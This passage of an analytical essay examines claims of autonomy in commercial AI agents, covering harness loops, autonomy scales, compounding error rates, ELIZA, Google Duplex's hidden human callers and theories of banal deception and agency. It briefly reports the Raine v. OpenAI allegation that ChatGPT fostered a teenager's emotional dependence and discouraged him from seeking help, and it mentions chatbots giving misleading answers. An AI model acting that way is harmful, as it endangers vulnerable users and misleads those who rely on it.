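# The Illusion of Autonomy in Commercial AI Products

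## What it means for an AI product to be autonomous

Many companies now sell artificial intelligence as something that works by itself. Their products, which they call agents, digital coworkers or autonomous systems, browse the web, answer customers, write software and update business records. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, 24 of which came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025.

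Some commercial AI products do work for long stretches without a person operating them, as their sellers claim. Critics object to the rest of the sales pitch. Larson and Natale, for instance, use the term "systemic illusionism" in arguing that the industry encourages people to believe that AI systems are independent. Whether a given product is autonomous depends on which sense of the word is meant, since it can mean that a machine does the job, that nobody has to watch it, or that it has a will of its own.

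### Automation, autonomy and agency

Automation means having a machine do a task that people would otherwise do. Operational autonomy is how much a system does, and for how long, without a person directing, approving or correcting it. A machine can automate nearly all of a task and still have little operational autonomy if a person has to approve every step.

Agency is the capacity to act for one's own reasons or goals, and people disagree about whether any AI system has it. An AI agent is a type of product in which a language model (a program trained on text to produce more text) is given a goal, then repeatedly chooses actions, uses software tools and reads the results until it stops. Calling a product an AI agent does not imply that it has agency. Staufer and colleagues make this distinction explicit in a footnote to their index, where they explain that they use "autonomy" to mean only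 automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition.

A system can easily have one of these properties without the others. A thermostat, which *Reckoning with AI Agents* (Simon, Ross Arguedas and Eggert) puts at the simplest end of the spectrum of agents, can run a heating system all winter without an operator, though it only reacts to temperature. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) describes factory robots as highly autonomous but without agency, since they act only inside the factory and affect only the thing they are making. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) compares an agent that has only a calculator but runs constantly in the background with one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback. The first has more autonomy but less of what the paper calls agency.

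Feng and colleagues use "intention" broadly, to mean any impetus for action, and they acknowledge that some people deny AI can have real intentions. Chan and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree and look for four traits: how far a system can reach a goal without being told how, how directly it affects the world, how much it behaves as if pursuing an objective, and how far ahead it plans. By this measure, a system that compiles a literature review from a one-line request is more agentic than a search engine. Both of these undemanding notions of agency are useful for comparing systems, but a system can rank high on them without anyone having shown that it has reasons of its own.

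### The loop inside an AI agent

Most AI agents consist of a language model, which can only produce text, and an ordinary program around it, often called the harness, which sends the model its input and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this design in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes it in Claude Code, a competitor to Codex.

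In Anthropic's example, a programmer asks the agent to fix the failing tests in a particular file. The harness combines this goal with standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it all to the model. The model may write out a plan first (Codex has a tool for keeping one up to date) or go straight to an action. To act, it produces a tool call, which is text in a fixed format that names a tool and specifies what to do with it. The first tool call here is a command to run the tests. The harness runs the command, adds the result (three failures) to the text so far, and sends everything to the model again. In the second round, the model makes a tool call to read the relevant files. In the third, it edits one of them and reruns the tests, which now pass. In the fourth, it reports that the bug is fixed, and the harness stops because the message contains no tool call.

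The loop ends when the model produces an ordinary message, whether or not the job is done, and Bolin notes that the message may be a question for the user. GitHub's *Agent loop* describes the harness of the Copilot agent as "purely mechanical" and leaves the choice of when to stop to the model. Since "done" is the model's own report, someone who wants to know whether the work is right has to check it or set up a test that does.

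At every step somebody has set limits. The developer builds the model and the harness, the deploying company puts the agent to work for its staff or customers, and the user gives it a job. One firm can fill two of these roles, and products differ in the details, but the usual division looks like this:

| Step | Developer | Deploying company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Writes system instructions that outrank the user's | Adds standing instructions of its own | Makes the request |
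| Plan | Trains the model and supplies any planning tool | Can restrict the agent to planning, with no edits | Reviews the plan, where the product allows it |
| Tool call | Supplies the built-in tools and default permissions | Adds or blocks tools, and can set rules that users cannot override | Approves or refuses actions that need consent |
| Result | Decides how the harness returns results and shortens a long history | Chooses which files, databases and services the agent can reach | Reads the log, if there is one |
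| Next step or stop | Sets the default caps | Caps the number of rounds or the spending | Interrupts the run, where the product allows it |

By default, Anthropic's kit for building agents has no limit on rounds or cost, though the company using it can set one. In the example above, a limit of two rounds would have stopped the run before the repair.

Permissions most visibly raise or lower a product's operational autonomy. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* explains that the harness enforces them in Claude Code, and that written instructions affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows. By default, the agent can read files freely but needs approval to edit them or run most commands. A user can turn off nearly all of these approval prompts unless an administrator forbids it. The same model may therefore need approval for every edit in one office and run unattended in another.

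Control is harder to trace when several firms share it. HubSpot's Breeze agents use OpenAI's models inside HubSpot's software and follow templates that the customer's staff fill in. Staufer and colleagues point out that neither the platform nor the business using it can fully see or control what the other contributes. In its framework for AI agents, Singapore's government tells organisations to allocate responsibility among developers, deployers, operators and end users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (*Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched*, 2026).

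### Five levels, by what the user does

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Feng and colleagues grade agents by the role that remains for the user. They illustrate every level with the same request, from a user who wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

At Level 1 the user is an *operator*, who does the planning and most of the research while the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report on demand. At Level 2 the user is a *collaborator*. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, the two divide the work, and the user can take over any part at any time. At Level 3 the user is a *consultant*. The agent plans and carries out the work but asks the user for preferences and expert knowledge, and the user can pause it or request changes but cannot take over. At Level 4 the user is an *approver*,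 whom the agent contacts only when it needs a password, gets stuck or reaches an action that requires sign-off. At Level 5 the user is an *observer*. The agent delivers a finished report, and the user's only control is an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent ranks low if its makers have it consult the user before each action, and a weak one can rank high if its task is narrow enough. They classified OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent from early 2025, as Level 2. Staufer and colleagues later applied the scale to the products in their index, placing the main chat assistants at Levels 1 to 3, browser agents at Levels 4 to 5, and business agents at Levels 3 to 5 once a customer had set them up, which is itself hands-on work. They relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not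 test the agents' behaviour, so these levels describe how the products are meant to run. How much deployed agents do unaided would have to be measured separately.

An agent can be rated highly autonomous and still do poor work. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of criteria and benchmarks, levels of autonomy can be based on how well the agent performs, on the agent's role or on the user's role. On the user-based scale, an agent that gives its user no way to intervene belongs at Level 5 even if it fails at half its tasks. These different scales may account for much of the apparent disagreement between the index and the survey, which repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) complain in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* that the field has no standard way of measuring autonomy.

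Feng and colleagues propose a test called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it scores below a chosen pass mark, a standby user gives it approvals, then advice, then closer help, until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level. This is a sensible way to test whether a product can do without its user, but it makes the level depend on capability again, because an agent can get a lower level just by being worse at the tasks.

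The scale has a larger gap when it is used to judge commercial claims. It measures only the involvement of the user, whom Feng and colleagues define as whoever makes the initial request. If a company employs fifty people in another building to correct the agent's work before the customer sees it, the product still looks like Level 5 to the customer.

### Five ways a claim of autonomy can mislead

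1. People secretly do the work. The company says that software performs the task, and workers perform some or all of it out of the customer's sight. To that extent even the claim of automation is false.

2. People secretly supervise or rescue the system. The software does act, but staff watch it, approve its moves or take over when it gets stuck. When they help from a distance and the company presents the machine as working by itself, the usual name is remote assistance. The automation is real and the operational autonomy is lower than advertised. Supervision in the open misleads nobody.

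3. The company overstates the system's reliability. No hidden staff prop the product up, and it does run alone, but it fails more often than a buyer would gather. The people it needs are the customer's own, who check its work and redo it.

4. The company presents its own decisions as the system's. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before it completes a purchase, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser, according to Staufer and colleagues, proceeds without such gates once a task has started. People at each firm chose that behaviour. To explain a bad outcome with "the AI decided" leaves those people out.

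5. The company, or the press, credits the system with intentions of its own. Everything else in the description may be accurate. Talk of what the system wants or cares about still adds a claim about agency, and no record of unaided work is enough to establish it. Chan and colleagues accept the criticism that such talk can mask human labour and human choices, yet they hold that agency in their narrower sense is real, and that people who rule it out will fail to notice when they hand over control.

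A product can have one of these problems without the others, and each requires different evidence. A long, properly logged run with no human involvement refutes the claim that people are secretly doing the work or rescuing the agent. It provides little evidence about reliability, which takes many runs to measure, and none about who chose the agent's permissions.

### Twenty steps at 98%

Overstated reliability is easy to miss because small error rates add up faster than most people expect. Take a task of 20 steps and an agent that gets each step right 98% of the time. Assume that errors are independent, so that a mistake at one step makes a mistake at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of getting through without any error is then 0.98 multiplied by itself 20 times:

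0.98^20 ≈ 0.67

If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and errors are independent, about a third of its 20-step tasks will contain at least one mistake. A company that counts steps could call this product "98% automated" in good faith, while its customers might still need a person for one task in three. At 40 steps, only about 45% of tasks would be free of errors. To complete 98% of 20-step tasks without error, the agent would have to get 99.9% of steps right.

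Real agents differ from this model, mostly in ways that help them. An agent reads the result of each action, so it can detect a failed command and try again. If it repairs half of its mistakes before they do harm, the share of tasks completed correctly rises from 67% to about 82%, and if it repairs nine in ten, to 96%. Errors can also cluster. A hundred 20-step tasks with 98% reliability per step contain about 40 mistakes, which spoil about 33 tasks if they occur independently but only four if they fall ten to a task.

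*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption directly on chains of up to 20 linked requests to business software. Multiplying the success rates for the separate subtasks predicted that models would complete about 41% of the 20-part chains. The 19 models tested completed 74%, excluding a small share of chains that no model ever passed. Self-correction probably does not account for the whole gap, because a 20-part chain rarely gave a model 20 separate chances to fail. The grader checked only the end result and those earlier parts on which later ones depended, and a typical successful run needed 14 calls.

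In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent's risk of failure stays constant for each minute of work, measured by how long a person would need. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would then have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. In 2026, Ord concluded that the risk more likely falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) contains an objection to this conclusion. If some tasks are easy for an agent and others hard, the hard ones fail early and the easy ones remain, so the average risk appears to fall even when the risk within each task is constant. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations by running the same tasks many times, but not from a single success curve across different tasks.

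An agent that has the chance to correct an error may not take it. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had a language model annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. The sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often agents recover, but it suggests that missing information is often not the reason they fail.

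Wan and colleagues also gave each model five attempts at every task. The best and worst models were seven percentage points apart when a task counted as passed after at least one success, and 44 points apart when all five attempts had to succeed. A single successful demonstration shows only that a model can complete a task at least once, which is the more lenient standard.

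## Theories of illusion in AI, from ELIZA to systemic illusionism

Programmers noticed early that people overestimate what machines do, and that designers can encourage this. In the early 1960s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that beat people at the simple board game five-in-a-row. He concluded that anyone who writes an "artificially intelligent" program is setting out to fool some observers for some time. He suggested measuring success by multiplying the percentage of observers who are fooled by how long they take to catch on.

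### ELIZA

In 1966 Weizenbaum, by then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a description of ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. ELIZA matched and rearranged text according to rules, which Weizenbaum kept in a separate file called a script. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated the kind of psychotherapist who mostly turns patients' remarks into questions.

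ELIZA searched each sentence for keywords and chose the one with the highest rank. One rule then split the sentence into parts, and another put some of those parts into a ready-made reply, exchanging "I" and "you" where necessary. In one of Weizenbaum's examples, the user types "It seems that you hate me". A rule that looks for "you", then any words, then "me" picks out "hate" and inserts it into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same rule would turn "you envy me" into a question about envy, though nothing in the program represents either feeling. If a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA printed a stock phrase such as "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

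ELIZA seemed to understand people largely because Weizenbaum cast it as a therapist, which led users to read intelligence into its replies. He pointed out that if a psychiatrist hears about a long boat ride and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient will assume the request has a purpose. The same words would sound ignorant from a travel agent.

Some people who tried ELIZA were hard to convince that no human was answering. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, exchanged a few messages with it and then asked him to leave the room. He told the story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, along with other reactions that disturbed him. The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his colleagues had proposed that a computer system could treat several hundred patients an hour, and some readers had taken ELIZA for a general solution to getting computers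 to understand language. Weizenbaum came to believe that even short exposure to a simple program could produce delusions in normal people. He also argued that computers should not do certain jobs, even if they are able to.

The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output resembles a person's is now called the ELIZA effect. Anecdotes like these do not show how common it was, and the secretary's request is ambiguous. She may have felt that she was confiding in someone, or she may just have wanted privacy for what she was typing. Still, she knew that ELIZA was a program, which fits poorly with the claim at the start of Weizenbaum's 1966 article that a program's magic crumbles once somebody explains how it works.

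### Google Duplex and banal deception

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, software that makes phone calls for users. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a recording in which a synthetic voice booked an appointment at a hair salon, using pauses and hesitations to sound more convincing. The employee who answered believed she was talking to a person. Simone Natale's *Deceitful Media* (2021), a history of how AI researchers have used knowledge about human psychology, opens with this call and the argument that followed. Some commentators, including the media scholar Zeynep Tufekci, called it deliberate deception. Others suspected Google had doctored the recordings, because the businesses never gave their names, there was no background noise and nobody asked for a contact number.

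In May 2019 *The New York Times* reported, citing Google, that human callers placed about a quarter of Duplex calls and that staff stepped in at some point in about 15% of the rest. A person was therefore involved in roughly 36% of calls (25%, plus 15% of the remaining 75%).

So Duplex could mislead both the people it called and the customers who used it. The salon employee thought the caller was human, and a customer whose booking went to a human caller could think software had made the call. Only the customer's mistake concerns operational autonomy. After the demonstration, Google promised that Duplex would identify itself on calls, which helps the employee but doesn't tell the customer whether a human made the call.

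Natale thinks the dispute over whether Duplex could pass for human missed a more common kind of deception. AI that talks to people relies on their readiness to respond to it as they would to a person, even when nobody misrepresents anything. Natale calls this *banal deception*, meaning deceptive mechanisms that are part of a media technology and help it fit into everyday life.

The argument starts from perception. A walker may mistake a bush for a deer, but the same ability to find patterns might on another day reveal a real danger. Media use such perceptual habits. Cinemas show still pictures quickly enough that the audience sees movement, and nobody considers this fraud. According to Natale, AI researchers have done something similar with social habits since 1950, when Alan Turing proposed judging computers by whether they could convince people that they were human. Researchers studied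 how users react to machines that seem intelligent, and designed for those reactions.

Natale gives banal deception five characteristics. First, it is ordinary. When the researcher Andrea Guzman interviewed users of Siri, Apple's voice assistant, they wondered whether it made them lazy or whether it was rude to talk to a phone in company, but showed little interest in the boundary between humans and machines. Second, it is useful, because a familiar manner makes a device easier to live with. Third, users are oblivious to it in that they do not think of it as deception, even if they knowingly play along and wish the assistant goodnight. Fourth, it has "low definition", meaning the medium offers few cues and leaves users to imagine the rest. Fifth, designers build it in, based on the users they expect.

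*Performing Intelligence* (Frankelis, 2025) lists ELIZA among the book's older cases. ELIZA was about as low-definition as a medium can be, because users saw only typed words. Natale also uses low definition to explain why voice assistants have become more influential than humanoid robots, arguing that people can project more onto a voice without a body. Cost would explain it just as well, since a voice assistant is software that comes with a phone, while a humanoid robot is an expensive machine that somebody has to build, deliver and repair.

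Natale describes deception as a spectrum from mild effects to fraud, and argues that studying the mild effects helps to explain the fraud. This answers the objection that if films and voice assistants both deceive, the word may seem to cover nearly everything. A companion chatbot such as Replika is designed to arouse affection, which Natale considers harmless in itself but less innocent if the company starts using it to influence users' politics. Natale cares much more about the outcome of deception than about whether it is present.

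This is a reasonable way to do ethics, but it makes "deception" a weak accusation. Saying that a chatbot deceives people in the way that cinema does tells a company very little until somebody shows what users get wrong and how the mistake harms them. The theory also has a limit that matters more for AI agents than it did for the voice assistants of 2021. Natale wrote about "communicative AI", systems designed to converse with people, and argued that much of what the field had produced gives an illusion of intelligence. The movement in a film exists only for someone watching it, but when a coding agent repairs a program, the tests pass whatever the programmer believes about the agent. An agent can arouse all the social responses that Natale describes and also do the job without help.

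### From single products to an industry

Larson and Natale's charge of "systemic illusionism" concerns the belief that AI systems are independent. This belief differs from the everyday response that the term "banal deception" describes, since a person can thank a voice assistant without having an opinion about whether it runs by itself. Other writers have offered differing explanations of how such a belief could spread beyond a single product.

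In *From Relational Personhood to Genealogies of Illusion*, Romele objects to theories that count an AI system as a social subject because people relate to it as one. Romele argues that these theories take people's responses as given and don't explain what produces them. An explanation has to include how an interaction is framed, the long history of techniques for deceiving audiences, and an economy that separates work from the people who do it. Pictures, text and sound in the media then stabilise the illusion, combining humanlike and machinelike cues so that AI seems both trustworthy and authoritative. Like Natale, Romele treats illusion as a structural feature of media rather than a moral failing, which leaves open how much any particular company is to blame.

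Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, describe the term "AI" as vague. It can refer to a method, a product, a whole infrastructure or a hypothetical future system, and speakers switch between these meanings without noticing. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, also denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies, and traces it to a grant proposal that John McCarthy wrote with three colleagues for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. For Luccioni and LaCroix, words such as "autonomous" and "agentic" add to the confusion by making software, hardware, security rules and human labour look like one actor, which hides the people who made the decisions.

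Luccioni and LaCroix's more original claim is that opponents of AI also contribute to the illusion. At protests, some posters show killer robots and others give figures for the water that chatbots use, as if these were all concerns about a single thing. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that people who fear AI as a single, increasingly independent force confirm the picture that companies use to promote their products. On this account, no one has to coordinate the illusion, because promotion and alarm reinforce each other.

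The mechanism is plausible, but Luccioni and LaCroix argue for it conceptually and do not measure whether protests change what anyone believes about AI. It also applies only to the general term "AI", which may well have no single referent. A particular AI agent may still work all night without supervision, and finding out whether it does requires examining that agent.

The same distinction applies to labour. *Challenging the Myth of AI Autonomy*, by Rani and Williams of the International Labour Organization, describes the people whose work goes into AI systems. Some write code and fine-tune models, while others, whom users rarely hear of, label, clean and expand the training data. Their work refutes the notion that AI operates without human involvement. It also supports the view, which the review *The AI of the Beholder* finds in Natale's book, that AI is never autonomous from people and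 society. But the work of making a product does not reduce its operational autonomy once it is running. Lifts, for example, take many people to build but run without an attendant. The human callers behind Duplex did reduce its autonomy, because the service depended on them each time they placed a call.

### Deception without intent

Philosophers and psychologists often reserve "deception" for cases where somebody means to mislead. Weizenbaum did not intend his secretary to confide in a program, and most designers of voice assistants would say they only wanted a pleasant product. If deception requires intent, much of what Natale describes is not deception.

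In *Digital media and the banalization of deception* (2024), Natale drops the requirement that deception be intentional, for two reasons. Companies publish little about how they design their platforms, so outsiders can seldom trace a design feature to a particular decision. Algorithms also help shape what users see, and it is doubtful that an algorithm can intend anything.

Neither reason is decisive. Intent can be present and relevant even when it is hard to prove. Courts convict people of fraud, which requires intent, on indirect evidence. Algorithms don't remove the question of intent either, because a company chooses to deploy them and can see what they do, so one can still ask what the people responsible intended.

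Dropping intent also creates some tension with the earlier book. Natale preferred "deception" to "illusion" there because it implies that someone is responsible, and so directs attention to the developers who work towards an effect. The two positions are compatible if developers can aim at an effect, such as making a voice feel familiar, without aiming at a false belief. But the more one emphasises what nobody intended, the less the word "deception" helps to identify who is responsible.

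On a middle position, a product feature would count as deceptive if the company keeps it because it misleads people, whatever the designers originally intended. The analogy is to a moth whose wings look like bark. The moth doesn't intend to deceive birds, but the pattern persists because birds mistake it for bark. One test is whether the feature would still be worth having if it stopped misleading people. Duplex's hesitations do badly on this test because they were meant to make the voice more believable as a person's.

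ChatGPT's word-by-word display of its answers is harder to classify. Natale argues that it invites people to see the software as human, and cites the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who considers it one of the reasons for the product's success. But language models do generate text piece by piece, and showing each piece as it arrives saves the user from waiting at an empty screen. The display would be useful even if it made nobody think of a person typing, so it is not deceptive under the middle position, though it can be under Natale's.

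Hicks and colleagues argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces text that looks true without regard for whether it is, and they distinguished this from lying because the model has no intention to deceive. Natale nonetheless counts chatbots' false statements as another case of banal deception, because they result from the system's normal operation. A user who acts on a false answer ends up with a false belief, but whether the company deceived that user seems to depend on what it led people to expect. A prominent, specific warning about errors would count in its favour.

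Wording can mislead even when no statement is false. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses the word "agent" as an example. Google defines AI agents as software that pursues goals and completes tasks for its users, but in everyday use an agent is someone who deliberates, has intentions and can be responsible for what happens. A company that uses the word can benefit from the richer everyday meaning and retreat to the technical one when challenged.

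### Users who know that it is a machine

People respond to machines socially even when they know that they are machines. Natale cites research by Pentina and colleagues, who found that Replika users could become strongly attached to the chatbot while fully aware that it was software. Macrine (2026), in *The Embodied Hijack*, similarly notes that people describe language models as knowing, wanting and deciding even when they know that the systems have no inner life.

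Natale's explanation is that people can believe and disbelieve at once, as followers of an online celebrity may know that the persona is manufactured and still feel close to the person. Another explanation is that people can react to a cue without even partly believing what it suggests, as a cinemagoer flinches at an explosion but stays seated. On this view, Replika's users have feelings for a program but no false beliefs about it. Those feelings may or may not be good for them.

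Stage magic is a useful comparison because the audience has agreed to the illusion. Coeckelbergh, in *How to describe and evaluate "deception" phenomena*, uses it to ask whether illusions created by speaking machines and computer games might deserve a more positive, or at least neutral, judgement. Similarly, *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) reserves a level for systems that are humanlike but make no claim to agency. Designers may want a machine to be humanlike so that people behave in a friendlier way, even when it is explicit about being a machine. The framework still classes this as deception, but as transparent deception. It would permit the highest level of deception only in rare, life-or-death situations.

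The comparison with magic does not extend to a product's performance. A theatre audience knows that there is a trick and has paid to see it, whereas someone who buys an AI agent may know that it is a machine but not whether staff correct its output, how often it fails or who decided what it may do without asking. The ELIZA effect is therefore a poor model for the whole problem of false autonomy claims, because the people at Weizenbaum's terminal could be wrong about ELIZA's understanding, but nobody was secretly typing the replies.

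In *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI*, Narwane, Gunawan and Kollnig (2026) apply Natale's idea to chatbots. Researchers have spent years cataloguing "dark patterns", visible interface tricks that push people into choices they did not intend, such as consenting to share data. Narwane and colleagues argue that a chatbot needs no such tricks because anyone who can type and hold a conversation can use it, and this ease of use hides its influence. Cues such as typing dots and sympathetic phrasing keep users responding by reflex. They conclude that users help to produce their own deception by filling the gaps with social expectations.

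They concede that it may sound harsh to call users complicit. Part of the problem is that the word implies blame. A user's imagination can contribute to an illusion without the user being at fault, just as a victim's trust contributes to a fraud. The distinction is especially important in their main example, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in which the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT fostered his emotional dependence and discouraged him from seeking help. If the allegation is true, the harm would be grave whether or not he ever mistook ChatGPT for more than software, so "dependence" describes it better than "deception" does.

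Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people and interviewed 12 about false or misleading output from ChatGPT, which they treat as banal deception. According to Narwane and colleagues, over-simplified answers were the most common type, at 53.64%. Participants became more cautious after encountering misleading answers, but came to trust ChatGPT more when they saw advantages in using it. This fits Natale's claim that people tolerate deception that is useful to them.

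However, the survey cannot measure how common banal deception is, because people can report only what they have noticed, and by Natale's definition banal deception mostly goes unnoticed. Narwane and colleagues present the percentage as a finding about how language models behave, but Zhan and colleagues studied people's perceptions of that behaviour. And an over-simplified answer about tax law, for example, gives the user a poor idea of tax law but not necessarily a false idea of how independent ChatGPT is.

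How well the proposed remedies work depends on how much understanding the illusion changes people's behavior. Natale wants to expose the mechanisms so that people stop taking them for granted. Narwane and colleagues suggest education, added friction, tools that help users intervene, and audits that follow conversations over time instead of relying on screenshots. Explanation alone will not stop people from responding to cues if, as Weizenbaum discovered, they keep responding even after they understand them. It could still affect what they do next, such as whether they check an answer before acting on it.

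### What would count against the theory

Natale offers banal deception mainly as a way of noticing things that other theories overlook, and a concept can be useful for that without being testable. The risk is that the concept ends up applying to every medium. It covers both the user who is fooled by a chatbot and the user who sees through it and plays along. Several of the claims around the concept are easier to test.

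Natale claims that deception is as central to how AI works as its circuits and data. Researchers could test this by giving some people an assistant that has a name and a voice and regularly says "I", and giving others the same model behind a plain interface that presents it as a tool. If the second group used it as often, as easily and as successfully as the first, the humanlike features would seem inessential, which would weaken Natale's claim. A similar finding for agents that work mostly in the background would weaken it less, because the claim is about AI that communicates with people.

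Natale also claims that mild and serious deception have the same roots. If so, people who respond more strongly to humanlike cues should be easier to mislead about things that cost them money or put them at risk. If these two tendencies are unrelated, the spectrum would be a convenient way to sort cases but would not explain fraud.

People may believe that a product works by itself because they have watched it do so, rather than because the industry encouraged that belief. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to describe the same product in different ways, ask people how much human help it receives, and compare their answers with records of the actual help. The claim that the industry encourages the belief would be stronger if people's estimates changed with the marketing while the recorded help stayed the same, and much weaker if the description made no difference.

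Such records matter because people who believe a machine works independently are often partly right. According to Google's figures for 2019, software alone handled nearly two-thirds of Duplex calls, so a customer who assumed that no human was involved would usually have been correct.

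## Arguments over whether AI systems are agents and who gains from saying so

Google's figures on how often Duplex finished a call without human help cannot settle whether Duplex was an agent, because people disagree about what makes a system one. Some look at how it is built, others at how it behaves, and others at how people treat it. The answer matters in practice because calling a product an agent may change who gets blamed when it does something wrong.

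### Agency as something people assign

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents Without Agency*, draw on sociology and linguistic anthropology to argue that agency is not a property inside a system. In outline, their argument is:

1. To treat something as an agent is to hold it accountable, which means praising or blaming it, expecting it to give reasons, and recognising that it has rights and duties.
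2. Accountability is a relation between that thing and other people, and it changes with the observer and the situation.
3. So nobody can find or measure agency by examining an AI model alone, and it makes no sense to say that models have "increasing agency".

Timaite and Castelle borrow their framework from Enfield and Kockelman, who divide agency into flexibility and accountability. A flexible agent can control its behaviour, design it to achieve something, and anticipate how others will react. They compared six definitions of agents from AI research of the 1990s with this framework, including the one in Russell and Norvig's well-known textbook. All six covered control and design. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's definition involved accountability. Under it, an agent that benefits from another's action may owe a favour in return.

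Timaite and Castelle suggest some everyday tests of whether people treat AI products as agents in the full social sense, such as whether you would blame an AI agent for failing, or give it a present and expect one back. They think that if these questions sound absurd, people do not yet treat the products that way. They also cite an experiment in which some people attributed agency to ChatGPT and others did not.

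That experiment shows that people disagree, but some of them may still be wrong, as when people disagree about whether a mushroom is poisonous. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) make this objection in *Transforming Agency* when they reject "social relationism", the view that social convention determines what kind of thing an AI system is. If being an agent only meant being treated as one, nobody could mistake a program for an agent, and ELIZA would have been an agent for anyone who treated it as one.

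Timaite and Castelle respond to the ELIZA case by arguing that a few impressed users are not enough to make AI agency a coherent idea. They expect it to become one only when people consistently hold the systems accountable or the law does so. They compare this to a licence, such as the permission to operate driverless cars that California has both granted and revoked. This is convincing for legal accountability, which a legislature can create, but a law cannot change how long a program has already run without help. Their framework leaves room for such facts, because they place what other researchers call autonomy under flexibility. Their argument therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that accountability depends on other people. Researchers can still examine a system and find that it does more without supervision than its predecessor did.

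### Where the blame goes

Timaite and Castelle also think companies have an incentive to present their models as agents. People normally expect a company to answer for what its product does, but if the public comes to see the product as an agent, some of the blame may move to the product, which has no money or reputation of its own to lose. Timaite and Castelle warn of "agency washing", in which corporations avoid liability for what their AI agents do. (This differs from "agent washing", the false claim that a product is an agent.) The danger would be greatest if the law made AI systems legal persons, which they consider unlikely in the near future.

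Governments can also present software as an agent. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a chatbot called Diella would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public contracts. The stated aim was to prevent corruption. Bender objects that these decisions almost certainly require judgement, and that elected officials who hand them to software are avoiding a duty.

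An incentive to shift blame does not show that companies try to do so, or that they succeed if they try. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite research by Stuart and Kneer suggesting that when a robot causes harm, people are more likely to look for another human to hold accountable. Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers morally responsible. Calling a product an agent could also backfire, because a company that has advertised it as needing no supervision will find it harder to blame a customer for failing to supervise it. A simpler explanation for the marketing is that companies expect agents to sell. The incentive argument seems more useful for predicting what a company will say after an accident than for explaining why it chose the word "agent".

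People can also lose sight of a company's role without anyone trying to hide it. In *Reframing AI discourse* (2017), Johnson and Verdicchio gave the name "sociotechnical blindness" to the failure to see the essential part that humans play at every stage of designing and deploying an AI system. They argue that talk of "autonomous" machines leaves these people out and suggests something like human autonomy, so the public misunderstands both what the machine is and who is behind it.

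Chan and colleagues agree with Johnson and Verdicchio about the hidden people but dispute their claim that designers control the behaviour of computational artefacts. Developers choose a machine-learning system's data, objective and training method, but the system may still do things they did not foresee. Chan and colleagues use the word "agency" partly to draw attention to this. They seem right about control, but the point does little to excuse developers. A company may be unable to predict what its agent will do with access to a customer's files, but it still decided to offer that access.

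The problem also predates agents. Bender cites four obstacles to accountability for software that Helen Nissenbaum identified in 1996: many people contribute to a system, licences disclaim liability, people accept bugs as normal, and it is easy to blame the computer. A company that sells an ordinary database can benefit from all four without calling it an agent.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several high-profile accidents and their press coverage, and described how responsibility for an automated system's behaviour can fall on someone who had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation that built it. Bender's examples of people in this position include pilots of highly automated aircraft and safety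 drivers in tests of self-driving cars.

When an AI agent causes harm, the obvious person to blame is the user who clicked "approve". Suppose an agent asks an accountant to approve 300 actions in an afternoon, and one of them deletes a year's invoices. The log will record the accountant's approval. Whether the accountant deserves the blame depends on whether the request made clear what would be deleted, and whether anyone could have checked 300 requests properly in that time.

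The nearest human is sometimes at fault, as when a safety driver whose job is to watch the road watches television instead. The term "moral crumple zone" applies only if the person had limited control, so someone has to establish that before using the term to argue that the blame is misplaced.

A moral crumple zone doesn't require anyone to think the machine is an agent. It may even work better if people see the machine as a reliable tool, since the human then looks like the part that failed. The blame therefore falls in different places in Elish's account and in Timaite and Castelle's. The company escapes it in both, though courts need not accept either account.

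### The case against agency in language models

Barandiaran and Almendros think the nature of a system settles whether it is an agent. Their argument is:

1. An autonomous agent must maintain itself as a distinct individual, have norms that arise from what it needs to keep going, and be the source of its own interactions with its surroundings.
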